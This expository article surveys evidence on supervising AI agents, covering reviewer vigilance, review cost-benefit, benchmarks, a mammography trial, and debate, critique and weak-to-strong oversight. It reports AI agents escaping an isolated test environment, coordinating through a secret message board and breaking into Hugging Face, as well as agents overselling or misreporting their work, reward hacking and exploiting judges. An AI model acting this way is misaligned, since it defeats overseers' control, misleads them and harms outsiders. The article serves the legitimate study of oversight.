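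The researchers then tried other ways to present the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65 per cent, although the tasks differed between designs. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the steps looked sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Sensible steps are weak evidence that an answer is right, since an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price.

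In the last study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, which is not a meaningful gain in so small a study. The published averages show that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from two fewer false alarms with the new one. The new interface did help participants find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect that the interface's green ticks, which repeated the agent's own claims about what it had done, may have contributed.

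These studies are small, and none of the participants was responsible for the consequences. But some of the conditions made mistakes easier to catch. Half of the answers in the last browser study were wrong, far more than a user would normally see, and everyone knew that their job was to judge them. An engineer who expects the agent to be right will probably catch fewer mistakes.

### What a supervisor needs

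Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does in ways that matter. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the likely results of stepping in. She needs enough self-control to keep her attention on the job and act on her own decisions. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what the role requires.

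Supervision fails for different reasons. Anthropic's testers could see the command on the screen and had a button to refuse it, so they had the power to act and most of the facts, but they probably lacked attention or a reason to care. The beginners in the Python study may have cared a great deal, but they couldn't see what was wrong with the code. An engineer who approves a set-up script without seeing its contents lacks the facts, however alert she is. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had less power than they seemed to. One tried to correct an agent that had gone wrong, but the correction didn't work, and the developer had to stop the agent and start again.

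Intentions are the easiest of the four conditions to overlook. The shop's engineer wants the payments fix released, so she gains something each time she approves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these conditions to research on job satisfaction, and argues that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating, which hours of clicking "approve" are unlikely to be.

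According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, how much of each condition is enough depends on the context, and the same supervision may be effective in one place but not in another. The conditions are useful for diagnosing why supervision fails, since a remedy that restores attention won't help a person who lacks the facts.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, drawn mostly from research on older kinds of automation. They present the list as a starting point and call for experiments to test it. The recent studies allow a rough assessment of some of the remedies.

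Planted errors have the clearest use, which is to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic's experiment in effect repeated a single planted error 1,053 times, and it provided this measurement where an approval rate of 97 per cent could not. A shop could do the same on a smaller scale, but it would need time to get a precise estimate. If it plants 20 errors in a month and the engineer catches 12, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 80 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise them as plants.

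It is much less certain that planted errors keep people alert. In the Python study, participants resolved 50 per cent of silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 9 per cent when one correct task came in between. The second figure is one success in eleven tasks by six people, so it may not replicate. If it does, people stay suspicious for only about one task after a failure, and a company would have to plant errors almost constantly. Feedback may work better. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of that rise.

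Breaks and rotation are a natural response to the decline during Anthropic's sessions. But even if breaks had kept every tester as sharp as at the start, the testers would still have approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Having the engineer write down what she expects before she sees the agent's recommendation is meant to prevent anchoring. The reasoning is good, and the practice should also make her errors less like the agent's, but none of the 2026 experiments on agents tested it. The closest thing they tested was the browser agent's list of requirements, which did well in the exploratory study but did not improve detection in the controlled one. That list came with the agent's own verdict on each item, so a list that the engineer wrote and ticked herself might work better. This would take her two minutes for a plan to change the payments system, but she could hardly do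 it for every command. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may like systems less when those systems discourage overreliance.

In ordinary use, people reject plans far more often than single commands, which is some evidence for having them review related actions together, in one batch or as a plan. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan.

Employers could also monitor the reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend less time on each approval as the day goes on. In the Python study, the people who resolved a defect had spent longer on the task and had gone without typing for a larger share of that time (62 per cent, compared with 43), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and cursor movements were not useful, and gaze was not a reliable signal. But a reviewer who knows she is being timed can wait before she clicks. Mitchell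 and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating reviewers from anyone who gains by approval, removing targets that reward volume, and making sure that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work. The recent experiments provide no evidence on the first two. They provide some evidence on expertise, since the difference between the beginners and the advanced programmers is larger than any improvement from a new interface in these studies.

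Skilled, unhurried review is therefore the best option on present evidence, but it takes a lot of time. If the shop's engineer receives 20 pieces of agent work a day and gives each the 10.8 minutes that successful participants took, she will spend 3.6 hours reviewing. At the pace of participants who missed the defect, she would spend 1.9 hours and probably feel just as sure of the result.

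## Which tasks most need a human supervisor?

Carefully reviewing all of the agent's work would take nearly half of the shop engineer's day, so she has to choose which pieces to review carefully. Five properties of a task should guide her: how easily someone can check the result, how soon a mistake shows, whether anyone can undo the action, how large the loss could be, and how unfamiliar the situation is to the agent. Two changes to the online shop are near opposite extremes on all five.

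| Property | New colour for the checkout button | New rule for retrying failed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | Anyone can see it | Takes knowledge of how banks respond after a timeout |
| Time until a mistake shows | Minutes | Days, when customers read their statements |
| Reversibility | One edit restores the old colour | Refunds return the money but may not bring back the customers |
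| Size of the loss | A few missed sales at most | A double charge for every customer affected |
| Unfamiliarity | Agents have done it countless times | This bank may send a response that the agent has never met |

Most tasks are more mixed than these. Deleting the customer database would cause a huge and perhaps permanent loss, but the command is easy to recognise, and the shop can keep a backup or block such commands. Tasks most need a skilled person when a mistake could cause a serious loss and the result is hard to judge.

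### When a review pays

These properties help to decide whether a review is worth its cost. The earlier test for that can be written as a rule: review an action when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss she avoids by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Ease of checking affects *d* and *c*. Quick detection and reversibility reduce *L*, because the shop can limit the damage afterwards. Unfamiliarity raises *p* and also makes it harder to estimate.

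Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's actions contain an error that would cost the shop $500, and reviewing an action takes two minutes of an engineer's time, worth $2. If she catches 60 per cent of errors, each review saves $3 on average, which is more than it costs. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, each review saves $0.68 on average, and the shop loses $1.32 after paying for her time. She has to catch at least 40 per cent of errors for the shop to break even.

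Better agents may lower *p* and *d* together. Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that its gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably harder to spot too. If *p* and *d* both halve in the example, the saving falls from $3 to $0.75. The shop would then stop reviewing, though one action in 200 would still contain a $500 error.

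The rule leaves out several important things, including false alarms. If the engineer also stops 5 per cent of harmless actions, and each wrong refusal costs $10 in delay, false alarms add about 50 cents to the cost of a review and halve her net benefit.

Reviews also help the shop learn. An engineer who finds that a payment identifier is missing can write a test that catches the same fault in every later change. The shop estimates *p* from her reviews as well, so if it stops reviewing because the agent did well last spring, it may not notice when a new model or a new bank raises the error rate. This is a reason to keep reviewing a sample of actions even where no single review would be justified on its own.

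Whether checks deter careless work is harder to assess. A human contractor who knows that the client inspects one job in twenty has a reason to do all twenty properly, to avoid losing the fee, an incentive that an AI agent lacks. If the agent's developer trains it on reviewers' verdicts, frequent checks could make careless work rarer or, as Wen and colleagues found, more convincing.

The most serious omission is catastrophic losses. Suppose one command in 100,000 would wipe out the shop's records at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is then $50 per command, and even a reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent of errors saves an average of $6.80 per command. If the true rate is one in 10 million, she saves about 7 cents. The shop can't tell which rate is right, because at 100 commands a day it would take 1,000 days to run 100,000. The average is also a poor guide for a company that the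 loss would put out of business, and the shop's owner may ignore losses that fall on customers or strangers. For such actions, it makes more sense to remove the agent's permission, or to require approval whatever the estimate of *p*, than to rely on the formula.

### Where errors are common and hard to see

The rule is easiest to apply when *p* and *d* are independent, but in practice they may be linked. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, that fall outside straightforward software engineering, or whose results a program can't easily check. If he is right, agents are least reliable on the work that reviewers find hardest to judge.

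Greenblatt's account is based on his experience as an expert, not on a count of failures. He calls the problem misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense", which doesn't require a hidden plan. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed that current systems are very unlikely to be scheming. A calmer essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and need help from other models only because there is so much to read. The two views are compatible, since Greenblatt did notice that the work was unfinished, though he is a specialist and was looking for problems.

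In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

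The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered that part of a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the damage came from a few early decisions. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, often for the faults that the authors later found most serious. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, though both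 finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An engineer who approved each command would have seen little wrong. The experiments ran, and the researchers found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results. Some subordinate agents misreported findings, five times in all, but the agent coordinating them had instructions to double-check and caught every case. The projects had no one to point out, on the first or second day, that the evidence was too thin to justify abandoning the original idea. Bowkis and colleagues list this kind of steering, deciding which directions deserve more resources, among the important research tasks that are hard to supervise.

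Such supervision might take an expert only an hour or so a day. We don't know whether it would have fixed the papers, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't run a version in which an expert gave advice along the way. They also studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves, in their own way. Some of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon speed up on its own. They did repeat one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date for the best agents.

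### Passing a test and satisfying a client

Unlike research, code usually comes with tests to check it against. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how far those tests can replace a person. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one if its proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) passes automatic tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes. They would have refused about half of the changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Many of these refusals were for reasons other than style, and The Decoder notes that the agents had often failed to fix the underlying problem.

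The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. Tests may also reject a solution that works, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. Tests take little effort to run, but somebody who knows the project still has to decide what a pass or a failure means.

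The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and reports. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare an agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began in October 2025, and on 15.8 per cent in July 2026. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by 10 November 2026, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was at 21.3 per cent.

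The best agent's success rate has risen remarkably in about a year, but a client who used it without checking would still get substandard work 59 per cent of the time. If substandard work wastes the $200 a job is worth, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of it, a review would save about $94 per project. At the success rate of October 2025 it would have saved $156, but few clients would have given an agent the work at all. At a success rate of 95 per cent it would save $8. Paid review could therefore grow as agents go from useless to fairly good, then shrink as they become reliable.

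Judging by the index, how long a project would take a person is a poor guide to how closely an agent's work needs checking. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the July results, found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Agents finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, and worst at projects where many files must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

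Jobs like the house are also awkward to check. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to find this out. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge that could open such files, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent.

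Even a perfect score on the index would not mean that agents could work without supervision. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this point about several such benchmarks. It observes that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the brief, which is supervision done in advance. Epoch AI has since tested six models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

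### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence that people can safely supervise less comes from breast cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal. As a safeguard, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could help decide which women needed both readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned over 105,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

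*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. It focuses on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due (or within two years of a woman's last round). Counting these cancers is a demanding test because they are ones that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards, whereas a higher detection rate could come from finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

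| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the accuracy figures from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that the AI-supported group had 29 per cent more detected cancers and 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists. The 44 per cent is a cut in the number of readings, which by itself is a poor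 guide to how many radiologists a hospital employs.

AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, goes further than the data by presenting the lower rate as an established benefit. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The safe conclusion is that the women did no worse with fewer human readings, and that screening caught a larger share of their cancers.

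The trial kept human supervision, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It reserved the second reading for the cases the AI system rated as highest risk, in line with the review rule. The shop could similarly have a second engineer review only the changes with high risk scores.

Reducing human supervision of coding agents would lack the evidence that made a smaller human role safe in Sweden's MASAI trial of mammogram screening. Doctors answer the same narrow question about every mammogram, and they usually learn within about two years whether the answer was right, so the researchers could count the missed cancers in both trial groups. The trial also needed over 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolments to the final results. Developers now replace their coding agents every few months, so a comparable trial would outlast the agent it was testing. MASAI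 suggests that high stakes alone don't rule out a smaller human role, provided that someone can measure the errors that get through.

### Agents that nobody stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around these controls, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible. METR and Redwood Research analysed the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they reported that the agents collaborated through a secret message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

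People were slow to connect the attack with its source. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

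CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

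The evaluation scores badly on nearly every property in the table. The situation was new, the agents took far more steps than anyone could read, and the harm fell on outsiders who could not undo it by stopping the test. Yet it may have looked low-stakes, because the models were supposed to be isolated. If the isolation held, *L* was small and close supervision was hardly worthwhile. The review rule is only as reliable as the estimate of the loss, and here that estimate depended on a barrier the agents could get past.

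OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out tighter network and access protections, regular automated security tests, more monitoring and alerts, automated checks of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a centralised process for responding to incidents. Most of these changes do not involve people approving more actions. The report also claims that the guardrails already protecting OpenAI's commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had guardrails that could detect the attack but had not applied them where its least restricted models were running.

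The evaluation needed a human for a few early decisions. Someone had to judge whether the isolation was strong enough before OpenAI started the evaluation with reduced safeguards, and someone needed the authority to halt the work when the first agents left their test environments. No reviewer could have approved every step taken by 1,200 agents, and a person clicking through their commands would probably have caught little.

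## Can AI systems supervise other AI systems?

No team of people could have followed all of OpenAI's 1,200 agents, but other AI systems could have. AI systems already search logs for misconduct and grade answers in training, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than the company's paid testers refused them. The obvious worry is that these checkers are AI systems too.

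### Who checks the checker?

Suppose the engineer at the online shop doesn't trust her coding agent, so she has a second AI system review its changes. She then faces Noah Smith's problem of who will guard the guardians. A third system could check the second, but she would have no independent reason to trust the last system, however many she added.

This regress argument holds only if each checker is as hard to trust as the system it checks. Often the checker is easier to trust, because checking work can be easier than doing it. For example, it is difficult to write retry code that handles every late reply from a bank. A reviewer can show that the code is faulty with just one sequence of events in which a customer pays twice, and the engineer can run that sequence to check the reviewer's claim. A weaker system that she trusts could therefore check a stronger one that she doesn't. This won't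 work for every task, because recognizing that a research plan is mistaken may take as much skill as writing a better one.

A checker can also be easier to trust because it does less. A classifier that only allows or blocks commands doesn't need access to the shop's bank account. Its developers can train it separately from the agent and test it on thousands of commands they already know are safe or dangerous.

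People can also audit a sample of the checker's verdicts. If the engineer re-examines 300 random verdicts and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the checker's error rate is below 1 per cent, even if it has given a million verdicts. The chain then ends with a person, and her workload doesn't grow with the agent's. But she can learn little from the sample about very rare disasters, or about mistakes that she can't recognise.

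A longer chain of AI checkers can work if each link is strong enough. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated the odds. They gave each model Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for evading supervision and for catching evasion. A supervisor with rating *G* beats a system with rating *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a supervisor who is 400 points behind succeeds one time in 11. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

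Suppose a developer wants to supervise a system that is 800 points stronger than the best model it trusts. If catching evasion is no easier than evading, the trusted model succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into four 200-point steps, with each model supervising the next, lowers that to 0.3 per cent. If the supervisor's task is easier by the equivalent of 400 points at each step, one big step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, four steps 33 per cent and eight steps 27 per cent. Small steps therefore help only where the supervisor has an advantage, and even then too many of them lower the chance of success, because any step can fail.

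Engels and colleagues measured the supervisor's advantage in four games between language models. When the supervised model is 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debates, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game in which players look for a hidden killer), 10.0 per cent in finding a deliberate flaw in code, and 9.4 per cent in preventing a simulated escape from an AI company. Success falls further as the gap grows. The games are crude and the models are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current systems. But the range suggests that a weak supervisor's chances depend heavily on the task, and even the best of these rates would be unacceptable for a dangerous system.

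Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give the supervisor a bigger advantage. They call this work scalable oversight, and it aims to let people supervise systems whose work they can't easily judge unaided.

### Critique

The simplest method is critique, in which one AI system points out faults in another's work and a person or a weaker AI system judges the result. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code in experiments in 2022 and 2024, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes a more disappointing result from 2024, in which a critic model called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

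Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge is also an AI system. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic built on the same model argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then gave a verdict. For comparison, they also ran the test without a critic, so the judge saw only the strong model's defense of its own solution. They could check every verdict because the puzzles had known answers and a program could test the code.

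In three of the five pairs of models, judges did better with a critic, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge verified less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a company could cheaply check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and whether the judge still verifies solutions when it has the critic's opinion.

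### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed the method in 2018, hoping an honest debater would expose mistakes the judge would miss alone. In experiments up to 2024, debate helped mostly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

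In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the subject. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which might be the false one, accuracy hardly changed (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

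The improvement is probably real, but people remain far from reliable, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too small to show clearly that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges started out much better informed, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of up to seven AI judges brought no significant gain. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

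Debate may be more useful for training models than for advising judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another experiment, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as Wen and colleagues' models had learned to exploit the weaknesses of their human raters.

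### Weak-to-strong training

Critique and debate are meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, while weak-to-strong training is meant to improve the student's performance even when the supervisor is poor. A small model labels examples, making some mistakes, and developers train a larger model on those labels. In the original experiments, which OpenAI researchers published in 2023, the larger model could end up more accurate than the small one.

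*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger model in each pair began at 75.1 per cent accuracy and its teacher scored 79.2 per cent. Training on the teacher's labels raised the larger model to 82.5 per cent. Correct labels would have raised it to 86.3 per cent, so the teacher's labels closed just under half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that figure.

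A student model can outperform its teacher partly because it already has much of the knowledge it needs, and training on the teacher's labels brings that knowledge out. The student also learns some things that only the teacher had learned before. It gained less when the two models' mistakes were more alike at the start.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a later experiment in which AI agents worked on improving the method. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 per cent of the equivalent gap in five days, while human researchers had closed 23 per cent in seven.

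Researchers can measure this progress because they have the correct answers and withhold them from the student. If people were the weak teachers of a system that surpassed them, nobody would have those answers, and a system that had learned to reproduce people's mistakes would look perfect to them.

### Shared blind spots

A second AI checker adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than average, but so did accurate models from different companies.

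Goel and colleagues found a similar trend across 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67 per cent of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

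Newer tests also suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one AI judge was confident and wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in at least 96 per cent of their verdicts on those cases. A few of these errors may be faults in the reference answers, but the result is a reason to be wary of using one AI system to catch another's confident mistakes.

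Panels of AI judges can still help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two panels of three models each and found that they beat their best individual member in most cases. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the gains are small when the judges' errors are highly correlated.

AI systems also tend to favour their own writing when they judge it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), the CV study that Noah Smith cites, Xu, Li and Jiang had seven language models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. Most of the models favoured their own versions even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with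 human-written CVs. Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or having it vote together with smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent.

The shop's engineer should therefore avoid having the model that wrote the payments code review it. A rival company's model would be a better reviewer, but it may also miss the bank's late reply.

### Dividing the work by confidence

If people's mistakes differ more from those of AI systems, dividing the work between them makes sense. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested a scheme in which an AI rater handles the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed.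 If the share was 62 per cent or less, as it was for 280 sentences, the scheme used the majority verdict of several human raters instead.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

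On the uncertain sentences, the people did worse than on the whole set but much better than the AI rater. They were workers from the recruitment site Prolific, not selected for skill at checking facts, so specialists might do better.

The effect of the assistance depended on its form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI system. In the experiment, people who saw the AI rater's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. Search results and quotations helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, a kind of one-round debate, made no significant difference.

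Assistance also stopped helping as the workers improved. With more practice, their average individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, showing them search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The scheme's main weakness is that people never saw the sentences the AI rater was confident about. The published figures imply that the best version still got roughly 170 sentences wrong, and that the AI rater was confident about some 125 of them. Better human raters for the uncertain cases couldn't have corrected those confident mistakes, and another AI judge might well have repeated them. If people checked a random sample of the confident verdicts, they would at least learn how common such mistakes are.

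Researchers who developed this approach have left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a non-profit with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first goal is to build better judges by combining people and AI systems.

### Automated alignment researchers

Supervisors also have to correct the faults they find. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes giving that job to AI agents. The paper covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, tried it for about 30 minutes and saw how it scored. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

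The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

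The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Anthropic, which supported the work, reports that on deception Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while people closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

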